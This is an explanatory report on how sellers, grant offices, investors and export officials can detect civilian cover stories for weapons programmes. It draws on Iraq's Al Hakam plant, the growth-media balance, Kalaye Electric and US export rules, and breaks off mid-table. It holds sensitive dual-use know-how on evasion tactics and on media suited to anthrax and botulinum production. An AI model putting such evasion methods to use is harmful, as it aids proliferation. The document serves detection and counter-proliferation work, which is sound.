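# Detecting civilian cover stories for dual-use projects in funding and procurement

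## What is a civilian cover story, and who is placed to detect it?

A civilian cover story is a false or incomplete civilian explanation for a project, purchase or affiliation that serves a military or weapons purpose. Governments and their suppliers have used such stories for decades, because a civilian label gives access to foreign machine tools, university laboratories, research grants, bank accounts and venture capital that a declared weapons programme could rarely get. Iraq, for example, built a biological weapons plant at Al Hakam and told inspectors that it made animal feed. The people best placed to detect a cover story are mostly sales staff, licensing officers, grant managers, university research offices and investors, rather than spies or weapons inspectors. They encounter the story in their ordinary work, as an order form or a proposal.

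### The basic terms

Goods, knowledge and research are dual-use when they have both civilian and military or weapons applications. A machine tool that cuts gearbox parts may also cut missile parts. The European Union's control list, as summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, covers electronics, computers, telecommunications, lasers and navigation equipment as well as nuclear materials. Listed items are still legal to sell, but exporters need an authorisation.

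The end use of an item is what someone will finally use it for, and the end user is the person or organization that uses it. If a hospital buys a laser for eye surgery, the surgery is the end use and the hospital is the end user. The shipping agent who signs for the crate is not the end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US controls on dual-use exports, expressly excludes forwarding agents and intermediaries from its definition of an end user. Buyers often name the end use and end user in an end-user statement, a signed declaration that the seller keeps on file or passes to the licensing office.

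Diversion means sending goods, money or results to a user or purpose other than the one declared. French authorities described a machine tool that in 2020 went to three European countries in turn, then the Middle East, and finally Iran, with the paperwork changing on the way. The case appears in *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025), published by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

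A front company is a firm that does business in its own name to hide the party it really serves. One Australian citizen used a series of Australian companies to broker North Korean trade in goods ranging from coal to missile technology, and in 2021 a court in New South Wales sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. FATF–Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) defines a shell company as one with no independent operations, significant assets or employees, and a front company as a fully functioning business. A reviewer who looks for an empty office may therefore catch a shell but will learn very little about whether a functioning business is a front.

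Due diligence is the checking people do before they fund, sell to or work with someone. For example, a university might look up a visiting scholar's home institute before sending the invitation. Much of due diligence is watching for red flags, which are listed warning signs that require or prompt a reviewer to ask more questions. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.

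### Four things an applicant can falsify

Buyers, grant applicants, visiting scientists and start-up founders are all "applicants" in this report, because each wants something and gives an account of themselves to get it. That account can be false about who the applicant is, whom they serve, what the project is for, or where the goods or results will go.

Identity is the simplest of these. In *Picking flowers, making honey* (2018), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Joske found that the Chinese military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities since 2007. Dozens of them obscured their military affiliation, some by claiming to come from academic institutions that do not exist. A specialist in antisatellite weapons went to the University of Michigan in 2007 under civilian cover. Most of the scientists appear to have been open about where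 they worked, according to a passage of the study quoted in The Washington Times (2018). But dozens is a minimum, because about half of those sent abroad went on short visits, and few of these visitors left any trace online.

An applicant may also give its real name but hide who controls it. Detecting this requires identifying the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever name is on the register. In a French case in which electronic components went to a sanctioned Russian company, one tactic was to transfer ownership to a wife who was not on any sanctions list. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The New Nuclear Research Reactor at Esfahan* reports that the Iranian state sets up private companies, or sells public ones to people close to power, and keeps total control of them. The register entry for such a firm may be completely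 accurate and still mislead readers about who controls it.

Most people take "cover story" to mean a false purpose. In February 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, asked to visit a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric. Iran replied that it was a watch factory that also made a few components for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran later declared that the workshop had been a primary site for developing and making centrifuges. The name means "electric goods", and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* (2005) infers that it was chosen as part of the disguise.

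Sometimes the destination is the only false detail in a file. In January 2024, US prosecutors charged four Chinese nationals with buying American electronic components through front companies in China and sending them on to Iranian military bodies. The prosecutors allege that the American sellers believed the parts were staying in China. Research results are even harder to track than components, because a scientist can carry them abroad in memory. In 2016, specialists at China's National University of Defense Technology, the main source of the military scientists Joske traced, advised students to choose foreign institutions primarily for their relevance to the students' work in China.

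One scheme can involve all four of these falsehoods, and often involves two or three. It helps to treat them separately because each needs different evidence, and confirming that a company exists addresses only one of them. Reviewers can use staff lists and publication records to check identity, ownership records and payments to check who is secretly in control, technical fit to check purpose, and shipping routes and later visits to check destination.

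### Covers that are partly true

Many military projects have a civilian side, so a visit may not settle whether a project is military. Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Center openly promoted a civilian research function, but its work centred on biological and chemical weapons, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Three Entities Targeted by Treasury for Supporting Syria's WMD Proliferation* (2007). The Treasury was explaining its own sanctions and set out little of its evidence. In a sanctions notice of December 2025, the UK government similarly names the centre as the Syrian regime's principal body for developing chemical weapons.

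A supplier who sold laboratory equipment to such a centre could have telephoned real civilian scientists and heard true answers. A supplier checking on a front company could likewise have reached real paying customers. Evidence of some civilian work is therefore weak evidence that the whole project is civilian. It is more useful to check whether the civilian work accounts for all the equipment, staff and money. Iran's reply about Kalaye shows another variation, in which the applicant admits a small part of the sensitive activity and so gives an innocent-sounding reason for whatever a visitor may notice.

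### Open dual-use companies and honest researchers

Two kinds of applicant look similar on paper and have no cover story at all.

The first is the company that openly sells to both civilian and military customers. A maker of satellite imagery, for example, may sell the same product to farmers and armies. This is lawful if the company holds the authorisations it needs, and some funders now look for such companies. The NATO Innovation Fund, a venture fund backed by a group of NATO governments, exists largely to invest in them. A military customer in the accounts is therefore not a sign of deceit, but failing to disclose a military customer, owner or purpose when asked counts against an applicant.

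Some researchers have not noticed a project's military application, or know less about it than their partners do. Scientists at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, worked on cloud computing with colleagues from the National University of Defense Technology, who were using cloud computing for combat simulations. An Australian in that position could call the project civilian in good faith. In other cases, everyone knows the affiliations but the parties still disagree about the label. Curtin University, also in Australia, insisted that its scientists' work with Chinese military experts on explosions and projectiles was civilian research and broke no law. Checking documents will not resolve that dispute, because it is about what counts as civilian.

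Ignorance is not always a defence. Under the BIS definition, an exporter has "knowledge" of a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and officials may infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. BIS therefore warns firms not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the real end use. A sales manager who deliberately avoided hearing about the missile application is thus in a different position from an engineer who never thought of it.

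### Three groups of reviewers

Three groups might catch a cover story: sellers and the export officials who license them; grant agencies and the research-security offices that protect universities from concealed foreign or military interests; and investors. They see different documents at different times and differ considerably in what they can do if they have doubts.

| Reviewer | What they see | When | Power to demand more |
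|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | The order, the stated end use, the delivery address, the payment terms | Before shipment | Can question the buyer and refuse the sale; cannot enter the buyer's premises uninvited |
| Export officials | The licence application and the seller's records, plus customs data and intelligence | Before shipment, if the item needs a licence; sometimes afterwards | Can refuse a licence; need foreign cooperation to inspect abroad |
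| Grant agencies and research-security offices | The proposal, CVs, declared affiliations and other funding, partners' letters | Before an award, appointment or visit, and at progress reports | Can require disclosure, attach conditions or withhold money; have little reach into a partner's institution |
| Investors | The pitch, accounts, ownership records, contracts, demonstrations | Before the money moves, then through reports to the board | Can make almost any document or visit a condition of investing; cannot compel outsiders |

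Of the three, sellers are the best able to spot technical oddities, because they know what their product does and what a normal customer asks about it. Their legal duty to look for such oddities is limited. Under the US guidance, a seller who sees no red flag may rely on what the buyer has said and has no general duty to verify it. Once a red flag appears, the seller must inquire, and if the answers do not remove the concern, must either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. Whether a seller has to inquire therefore depends largely on whether the cover story contains anything odd enough to count as a red flag.

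Officials can require information that sellers can only request. EUR-Lex lists what an applicant for an EU authorisation must supply, including the end user, the destination and the end use, and exporters must keep detailed records for five years. Unlisted items can also need authorisation if they are intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Officials can also investigate the seller. In 2022 a Portuguese company tried to export motors suitable for drones through a freight forwarder in the United Arab Emirates, with a Kazakh company as the supposed destination. The exporter abandoned the sale when questions arose about where the motors were going, but apparently learned to use another route. The authorities kept watching and found that in 2023 it had exported other security and defence goods, probably to Russia, through Serbia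 and Hong Kong.

Grant agencies and universities see the project much earlier, when there may be nothing to ship and the end use is described only in a paragraph about future benefits. Their reviewers are mostly scientists assessing scientific merit, and a sound proposal can come from a person with a false affiliation. Ordinary funding decisions have put public money into joint work with military partners. One professor at the University of New South Wales, for example, worked with Chinese military scientists on Australian Research Council grants worth $2.3 million. ASPI, the institute that published Joske's study, has since written that universities already have systems for managing such collaborations and should strengthen them. Export law can also apply to researchers, since the EU counts a researcher who electronically sends controlled technology abroad as an exporter.

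Before they sign, investors can investigate more freely than any other group. No statute limits them to the questions on a form, and a founder who wants the money will usually show them the accounts and the workshop. But they also have the least official help, with no customs data or intelligence service to draw on, and many look mainly for commercial risk.

All of these reviewers except the officials stand to gain from saying yes. The seller wants the order and the investor wants the deal. Joske notes that universities in Australia and the United States turned to China for collaboration partly because their domestic funding was flat or falling.

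### Paper that the applicant supplied

The main difficulty is that a reviewer mostly sees documents that the applicant wrote or chose. The buyer signs the end-user statement, the scientist fills in the affiliation, and the founder picks which customers an investor may call. Honest and dishonest applicants submit the same kinds of documents, and dishonest applicants have more reason to make sure theirs look in order. FATF reports that procurement networks commonly use false end-user certificates, bills of lading and other shipping documents. The banks that move the money often see less than the seller does, because a wire transfer typically carries little information about its purpose, and in open-account trade the bank gets no information about the goods.

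Some evidence comes from outside the applicant's file. An Iranian opposition group publicly named Kalaye Electric before inspectors asked to see it, and environmental samples later showed enriched uranium there even though Iran had removed equipment and moved internal walls. Few sellers, grant officers or investors will ever have a tip or a laboratory result that good. They usually have to look for evidence that a dishonest applicant would find hard to produce, in a file made up largely of evidence that is easy to produce. Such a file can remain convincing for years. The scheme that US prosecutors described in January 2024 allegedly began by May 2007 and was still supplying Iran in July 2020.

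## What gave past weapons programmes away when they posed as civilian work?

UN inspectors recorded in unusual detail what they missed and what they eventually caught at Iraq's Al Hakam plant. They could enter the site, take samples and question the staff, which no supplier or grant office has the power to do. Even so, almost four years passed between their first visit in September 1991 and Iraq's admission in July 1995 that the plant had made biological warfare agents. Simple arithmetic about a purchase of laboratory supplies helped force that admission, and ordinary reviewers can do the same kind of arithmetic.

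### One programme, two cover stories

Foreign companies largely designed and built Iraq's chemical weapons complex near Samarra, and the presence of their contractors gave away its purpose. Iraq had learned from this when it built Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant, between March and December 1988 in the desert about 60 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. About 20 large buildings were scattered over roughly three by six kilometres, according to the United Nations (1996). Iraq used no foreign contractors there, classified the location, and issued purchase contracts in the names of other Iraqi organisations, according to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a history by the UN inspectorate that worked in Iraq in 2002 and 2003. Nobody abroad identified the plant as a weapons facility before the 1991 Gulf War, and coalition aircraft did not bomb it.

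After the war the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its weapons of mass destruction, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check. Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. In May 1991 it listed Al Hakam as a civilian facility for the future production of vaccines or single-cell protein, meaning yeast or other microbes grown as animal feed. That summer, before the first biological inspectors arrived, Iraqi staff removed documents, decontaminated buildings and rearranged equipment at the production sites. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* explains that Iraq still needed an innocent reason for owning foreign equipment, because it probably assumed the inspectors already knew about it.

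Iraq had a different explanation for its growth media, the nutrient mixtures on which laboratories grow bacteria. A state purchasing body, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, had bought tonnes of them in 1988. Iraq said the division was buying for the Ministry of Health and hospital laboratories used the media to diagnose infections. On paper, these purchases had no connection to the animal-feed plant.

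### Why early visits did not expose the plant

In September 1991 the first inspection team at Al Hakam took samples from several pieces of equipment, and an outside national laboratory found no biological warfare agents in them. But the team's report listed many features that looked odd for a feed factory. Air-defence units ringed the site, some structures resembled bunkers, and the areas of the plant were far apart. Iraq had built the plant hurriedly and brought in machinery from other sites, although the economic case for making protein there was weak. The inspectors suspected that Iraq had planned the plant as the next stage of a weapons programme. They had no evidence that it had made a weapon agent, and UNSCOM carried out only one limited inspection in 1992 and another in 1993.

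Foreign intelligence did not help much. Governments told the inspectors about suspect sites, some supposedly with underground structures, but did not name Al Hakam. None of the suspect sites that the inspectors visited turned out to belong to the programme.

Meanwhile, Al Hakam was starting to do the civilian work its cover story described. UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* records that the plant operated as a civilian complex from 1991 to 1995 and expanded. It made animal feed, mostly by drying yeast from brewery waste. It also made 40 to 50 tonnes a year of a bacterial insecticide, which farmers found awkward to use. The agriculture college of the University of Baghdad tested some of the protein as chicken feed. By the end of 1995 the plant had 210 employees.

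The plant made very little feed, however. Its director put Iraq's demand for single-cell protein at 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year. Al Hakam made 4.4 tonnes from brewery waste in the last three months of 1992, 9.8 tonnes in 1993 and 6.1 tonnes in the first eleven months of 1994. Its best year's output was about 1/20,000 of the lower estimate, and a large new unit under construction would have made only about 500 tonnes a year. UNMOVIC suggests that the expansion may have been part of the deception, since it let the staff keep working with large-scale equipment. But low output is poor evidence of deception in a country under sanctions. The breweries had cut production to a quarter of its earlier level and spare parts were scarce, so a genuine feed factory might have made just as little.

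One inspection team apparently cleared the plant. According to Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official, in *Saddam's Secrets* (1999), the internal report of an April 1994 inspection ruled out weapons production at Al Hakam because the site lacked proper containment, the barriers that keep dangerous microbes away from workers and the surroundings. Its writers also believed that UNSCOM had nothing left to discover about Iraq's work in biology. The report infuriated some of the team's own members and UNSCOM's weapons analysts. UNMOVIC confirms that inspectors made this assumption about containment in this period, but does not attribute it to that visit.

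The assumption was wrong, because Iraq had already made the agents there in 1989 and 1990. The inspectors had in effect judged the building by the standards of a careful laboratory, which a government willing to endanger its workers need not meet. The lack of safety equipment was therefore weak evidence of what Iraq had done. The presence of such equipment was more informative. The plan for Al Hakam included costly air filtration for a building that Iraq described as an animal house. Such filtration is useful to a laboratory that infects animals but not to a feed plant. Iraq replied that the filters would stop animal diseases from spreading. A potential supplier said that Iraq had also ordered a similar system for the laboratory building. Iraq denied this, and when the inspectors asked for the ventilation plan, it told them that this page of the drawings was missing.

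### The growth-media balance

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM stopped looking at sites one at a time and reviewed everything it had, including inspection results, its technical talks with Iraq and information from governments. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a digest of the UN reports by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the review included an attempt at a material balance for equipment and growth media. A material balance compares what someone acquired with what the declared activity could have consumed. In its simplest form:

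unexplained amount = amount acquired − amount still in stock − the most that the declared activity could have used

UNSCOM (1995) reported to the Security Council in April that Iraq's import division had bought nearly 39,000 kg of complex growth media in 1988 alone. By Iraq's own declarations, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year between 1987 and 1994. At that rate the purchase would have lasted them about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five. The hospitals could have used at most a tonne before the guarantee ran out, under 3% of the purchase.

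The inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Even if the hospitals had used nothing but this purchase for all seven years from 1988 to 1994, they would have consumed at most 1.4 tonnes, leaving more than 15 tonnes unexplained. UNSCOM complained that Iraq's declarations of hospital use were imprecise and kept changing, but the result does not depend on a precise figure. If the hospitals had used ten times the declared amount, the purchase would still have been enough for almost twenty years.

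The packaging did not fit hospital use either. Growth media spoil quickly once opened, and a diagnostic test needs very little, so hospitals normally receive packs of 0.1 to 1 kg. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg. Even the smallest drum held more than six weeks' supply for all the country's hospitals combined. Large drums make sense for a factory that uses a whole one at a time. The import division had also bought only a few of the many types of media that hospitals need, leaving out the ones they use most often. The types it bought suited the production of anthrax and botulinum toxin, both of which Iraq admitted having studied for the military.

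Together, these mismatches are more persuasive than the quantity alone. A clerical error could explain the quantity, but not the size of the drums or the choice of media. Any supplier told at the time that the drums were for hospitals could have asked about them immediately, without knowing the national consumption.

### How Iraq explained the gap

Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake in both quantity and packaging. Inspectors could test that claim against Iraq's other purchases. Someone who has accidentally bought far too much does not normally buy more, yet UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990 and found evidence in Iraq of additional supplies in large packages. The Ministry of Health also did not act as if it had an enormous surplus. It kept buying small packs through its own import division, including kilogram quantities of two media only months after the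 other division had bought 2.25 tonnes of them.

Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of media to hospitals around the country in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the records of its distribution and use. If so, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. The hospitals that had supposedly lost all their media never received replacements, although Iraq still had tonnes of the same media in good condition in storage.

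Iraq also produced documents as evidence that a Ministry of Health store had received the media and sent some of it to regional health centres. It later admitted that it had "recreated" these papers and said that the originals were lost or destroyed. For a while, the file therefore contained the records that a reviewer would have asked for. But Iraq could not change the figures held outside the country. UNMOVIC lists information from former suppliers, about equipment and large quantities of media, among the evidence that discredited the story.

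One supplier also confirmed to UNSCOM that the import division had tried to order particular virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq flatly denied. Iraq had also falsified the end-user certificate for a fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes. The fermenter was for Al Hakam, but the certificate named a different site and organisation. An end-use check at the stated address might have revealed this years earlier, because the fermenter would not have been there.

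In 1988, Iraq tried to buy large fermenters for Al Hakam and specialised dryers abroad, but the prospective suppliers could not get export licences from their governments. The refusals kept that equipment out of the plant but did not expose the plant itself. Iraq instead moved smaller fermenters there from a veterinary laboratory and an older protein plant.

### From the review to the admission

After the autumn review, new UNSCOM teams went to Iraq and interviewed more than 50 people. From December 1994 they also audited the ten priority sites where Iraq's declarations differed most from what earlier inspectors had found. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes a broader move from verifying declarations to investigation and forensic analysis. Investigators can start with a supplier's invoice and ask why the goods are not on the applicant's list, whereas inspectors verifying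 a declaration start with the list and look for errors in it.

In February 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusion that Al Hakam was a purpose-built weapons plant. Iraq denied everything. The Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995) summarises a discussion among Iraq's leaders on 5 February about how UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, might interpret the biological file. In March Iraq submitted a new "full, final and complete" declaration, which repeated that it had only ever had a small research programme with ten staff. UNSCOM thought the declaration was so far from the evidence that there was no point in checking it.

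Accounts differ on how certain the inspectors were by then. A 1996 UN report, as summarised by FAS, says they had reached an "unequivocal conclusion" that Iraq had produced biological weapons. In April 1995, UNSCOM told the Security Council only that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the materials to make agents for weapons and had used some of them for that purpose. The later report was written with hindsight. The April wording better reflects what a material balance can establish, because the figures showed that the hospital story was false but not what had happened to the missing 17 tonnes.

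Bargaining also played a part in the admission. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records that in late May Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, offered to address the biological issue in late June if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. He wanted UNSCOM to declare the chemical and missile files closed, and the nuclear inspectors to close theirs. During the same visit Iraq refused even to meet UNSCOM's biological experts. In June Ekéus reported to the Security Council that Iraq had met most of its obligations on chemical weapons and missiles, and Aziz found enough in the report to go ahead. On 1 July 1995, in a short oral presentation, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. It still denied having put any agent into weapons. UNMOVIC credits the admission to pressure from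 the inspectors, especially their work on the growth-media balance. That seems fair, but Iraq held out for almost five months after hearing the inspectors' conclusions, and made the admission when it hoped to gain by it.

Five weeks later General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, fled to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for hiding information, withdrew its 4 August declaration, and on 17 August described a much larger programme with filled bombs and missile warheads. On 20 August UNSCOM obtained a large cache of documents. Iraq had admitted what Al Hakam was before Kamel left, although his defection is sometimes credited with exposing the plant. The weapons and two more production sites became known after he left. In 1996 Iraq demolished the whole Al Hakam complex under UN supervision.

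### Limits of a material balance

Once Iraq knew that the inspectors were adding up growth media, it could adjust its story to fit. Its draft declaration of July 1995 gave new figures for the agents it had made and the media it had used, and UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had manipulated both to account for the missing media. Similarly, Iraq declared in 1992 that it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles, when the true figure was 83, because the extra six helped to hide that it had been making its own engines. Both episodes suggest that a balance is only as reliable as the independent figures in it, because an applicant who provides both the amount bought and the amount used can make them agree.

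UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) says that the inspectors could not present a material balance for biological weapons because neither side of the balance had a firm basis. But a supplier's figure and a rough upper limit on hospital use were enough for the growth-media calculation, because it only had to show that the hospitals could not have used as much as Iraq bought.

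Accounts of the total differ slightly, but both figures are more than the hospitals could have used. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who set up and ran the biological monitoring in Iraq, gives 42 tonnes imported before 1991 and 20 tonnes missing, according to *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, The Trench's summary of her 2022 paper. UNSCOM's figure of 39 tonnes covered only 1988, so the later purchases may explain the difference.

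The 1999 letter also acknowledges that Iraq had substantially misled UNSCOM for four years, and that UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions that had generally rested on taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

### Shorter cases

**The pesticide project at Salman Pak.** In 1991 Iraq admitted that a military research programme had worked at Salman Pak, a site south-east of Baghdad, but it said nothing about pesticides there. When UNSCOM later produced evidence that the import division had bought four filling machines in 1989, Iraq replied that they were for a biological pesticide project at the site. It gave the same explanation for a spray dryer, a machine that turns liquid into powder, but the dryer's specifications suited a weapons programme and not pesticide production. Iraq also contradicted itself about the filling machines. It said that bombing had destroyed them but could show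 no scrap, and it had previously declared that it had moved all the equipment out before the bombing and lost none. Iraq mentioned the pesticide project only after UNSCOM had produced evidence of the purchases. A reviewer can look for the same pattern by checking whether anyone mentioned a civilian project before its purchases were questioned.

A foreign company built the Al Dawrah plant on the edge of Baghdad to make vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, which is common in Iraqi livestock. In 1990 the weapons programme took it over and made botulinum toxin there. By the time inspectors came in 1991, Iraq had returned the plant to the Ministry of Agriculture and removed all trace of the weapons work. The inspectors visited repeatedly until 1995. They recognised that the equipment could make weapon agents, but saw no change from the original design and concluded that the plant was legitimate.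 They did not sample the equipment extensively. Iraq disclosed the weapons work only in August 1995, after Kamel's defection.

Al Dawrah is a harder case for reviewers than Al Hakam. It really had been designed for its stated civilian purpose, so comparing the building with that purpose could only reassure them. The same applies to Al Fudaliyah, an agricultural and water research centre near Baghdad where Iraq made another toxin in 1990 without significantly altering the site. Inspectors who saw the buildings in 1991 found them abandoned, took no samples, and did not learn of the centre's role until Iraq told them. A false account of a site's recent use is much harder to detect than an odd building, and someone who worked there may be the only person able to correct it.

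A triggered spark gap is a high-voltage switch that has medical uses but can also help detonate a nuclear weapon. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, the US audit agency, described two people who arranged to buy several American-made spark gaps and export them to Pakistan, falsely stating that the parts were for medical use. In 2005 a court sentenced one of them to three years in prison for export violations, in what became known as the Karni case.

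"Medical use" was a good cover because hospitals do buy spark gaps, so a seller who checked only that would have found nothing wrong. A seller applying the growth-media method would also need to know which hospital the parts were for, what equipment it had and how many spark gaps that equipment used up in a year. Modern red-flag lists now include questions like these. Such questions are most useful for large orders. If a buyer asks for only as many parts as a real hospital would need, the quantity isn't suspicious, and the seller has to check who the buyer is and where the parts end up.

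### What exposed each case, and what is missing

The table adds Kalaye Electric, the Tehran workshop described earlier, because it shows a route that none of the Iraqi cases took.

| Case | Civilian explanation | What did not fit | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth media, Iraq | Hospital diagnosis | Quantity, drum size, types of media, later purchases | Quantities and specifications, with information from suppliers |
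| Al Hakam plant, Iraq | Animal feed | Air filtration, layout, secrecy, false end-user certificate | Specifications, supplier information and the growth-media balance, then Iraq's admission |
| Salman Pak equipment, Iraq | Biological pesticide | Dryer specifications, changing accounts | Purchase evidence that inspectors put to Iraq |
| Al Dawrah plant, Iraq | Livestock vaccine | Nothing that inspectors recognised | Iraq's disclosure after an insider defected |
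| Al Fudaliyah centre, Iraq | Agricultural and water research | Nothing that inspectors recognised | Iraq's disclosure after an insider defected |
| Spark gaps for Pakistan | Medical use | The true destination and purpose | A US criminal case |
| Kalaye Electric, Iran | Watch factory | Traces of enriched uranium | An opposition group's tip, then environmental samples |

The table doesn't establish that quantities and suppliers generally expose more covers than intelligence does, even though they appear more often in the last column. Five of its rows come from a single country after it lost a war, where inspectors had unusual access and governments passed on information about what their companies had sold. The balance might be quite different in another country.

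A more serious problem is that the table includes only covers that failed. Nobody can list the ones that are still working or that worked until the project ended. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how often any check succeeds. It may also make covers look clumsier than they usually are, since clumsy ones are more likely to be discovered. UNMOVIC concluded from Iraq that a secret weapons programme cannot be hidden in its entirety from an effective inspection system. That may be true, but inspectors would not have known about a programme that was entirely hidden, so it could not have counted as evidence against this conclusion.

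The list of Iraq's biological weapons plants is probably close to complete, because a US-led team searched the country after the 2003 invasion. Al Hakam, Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah had all made agents in 1990, and in 1991 Iraq passed all three off as civilian. UN inspectors worked out the true purpose of only one before Iraq admitted anything, despite more than three years of a kind of access that no funder or supplier will ever have. Three plants in one country are far too few to give a general detection rate.

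Staged tests can also show how a cover succeeds. GAO's investigators set up a bogus company with a website and a rented mailbox, and in January 2009 used it to buy a triggered spark gap from an American manufacturer by email for $735. Foreign nationals had tried to buy from the manufacturer before, and it required new customers to state their name and the end use on a form. It did not question the investigators' answers, and it quoted a price for up to 100 more. It learned the truth only when the investigators contacted it to explain. The manufacturer had broken no law, because sellers in the United States had no duty to investigate a domestic buyer. Kutz also reported that the investigators posted dummy versions of two other sensitive parts abroad without anyone stopping them. These tests do not yield a detection rate either, because the investigators were not trying to buy a representative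 sample.

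## How do sellers and export-control officials test a buyer's stated purpose?

The American firm that sold a spark gap to GAO's bogus company asked for a name and an end use, and accepted the answers without checking them. An exporter has to do more. Between the order and the delivery, the exporter, a freight company and sometimes a licensing officer each check the buyer's account against other information, and an official may visit the buyer afterwards. Many of these checks take little time or money, and several use only information from the buyer.

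### One sale from order to delivery

Suppose a US manufacturer of vibration sensors receives an order for 40 of them from a foreign engineering firm it has never dealt with. The firm says it monitors bridges.

The manufacturer first looks up its sensor on the Commerce Control List, the US list of dual-use goods, to find the classification number that helps determine which destinations need a licence. Some vibration sensors are suitable for guided bombs and are on the list, while others are not. The manufacturer learns nothing about the buyer from the classification, but if it classifies the sensor wrongly, officials may never see the order.

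The company then checks the names of the buyer and any agents against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the restricted-party lists of the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. The government updates it daily, according to *Know Your Customer Resources*, a set of BIS training slides by Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz. A match is informative, but the lack of one means little if the buyer registered its company recently. Officials sometimes fill this gap by giving sellers information they could not have learned from the order. JD Supra's *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk* describes "red flag" letters, which warn a seller that a particular customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item before.

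A buyer that is not on a restricted list may be owned by a company that is. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. It also imposed a stricter duty than usual on exporters who knew that a buyer had a listed owner. They had to work out the size of the owner's stake or, if they could not, get a licence if the owner's listing would require one. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes "significant tumult" over the rule, which BIS suspended after about six weeks, initially until 9 November 2026.

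Next the manufacturer asks for an end-user statement. The buyer writes that the sensors are for bridges, gives the address where it will keep them, and promises not to resell them to prohibited users. The signature proves little, but the statement commits the buyer to details that somebody can check later. Iraq's certificate for a fermenter, for example, gave a false address.

The manufacturer also has to decide whether the order makes sense. If a bridge typically needs eight sensors, an order for 40 would equip five bridges, and the sales staff can ask which ones. They can also ask who will install the sensors and whether the bridges' owners have commissioned the work. The answers may identify people outside the buyer's firm.

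If the sale needs a licence, the application goes to BIS, where officials can compare it with intelligence and the buyer's earlier purchases. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives an average processing time of 62 days and a total of about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025. Officials rarely visit a buyer before deciding. BIS completed 54 pre-licence checks in the fiscal year, roughly one for every 560 applications.

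A freight forwarder arranges the shipment, often files the export declaration, and may see things that the manufacturer does not. Kawasaki and colleagues list as a warning sign payment by a company that is outside the destination country and has no apparent connection to the deal. They also warn manufacturers about forwarders who file inaccurate declarations or will not provide copies.

### Knowing, and having reason to know

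Most goods are on no control list, and many of them are useful to a weapons programme. US law therefore includes "catch-all" controls, which apply based on an item's use or recipient. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* explains that these can require a licence even for unlisted goods. If the vibration sensor is too simple for the list, the manufacturer may usually sell it abroad without a licence, but not if it knows the sensor is for a prohibited missile project.

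Having reason to know counts too, so a seller cannot escape these controls by deliberately avoiding information. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the official "Know Your Customer" guidance, adds that what one employee knows can count as the knowledge of the whole firm. If an engineer hears the bridge company ask about missile tests, the firm may be liable even if the export manager does not hear it. BIS therefore advises firms to have a procedure for passing such information to a senior person who can evaluate it.

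A red flag may have an innocent explanation. The bridge company, for example, may have declined training because it already employs a specialist, whom it can name. If the seller finds no explanation and ships anyway, prosecutors may later use the unresolved flag as evidence that the seller had knowledge.

Sellers have a strong financial reason to check a buyer's stated purpose. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials for exports to a listed party. BIS describes the amount as the statutory maximum.

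### Red flags by what they compare

Most of the 29 red flags in the BIS guidance describe a mismatch between two things the seller can find out. The general flags come first, and many of the later ones concern advanced computer chips.

| What the seller compares | Examples of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| The product and the buyer's business | A distributor with no factory orders chipmaking equipment that suppliers normally customise for the user |
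| The product and the country | Chipmaking equipment is going to a country without an electronics industry, or the equipment needs the wrong voltage |
| The quantity and what the country could use | An order for military parts would service 100 vehicles or aircraft, but the country has only two |
| The buyer and a normal customer | The buyer does not know how the product performs, declines routine training, or offers cash for something that customers usually finance |
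| The delivery and the stated destination | The final address belongs to a freight forwarder, or the route or packaging is odd for the destination |
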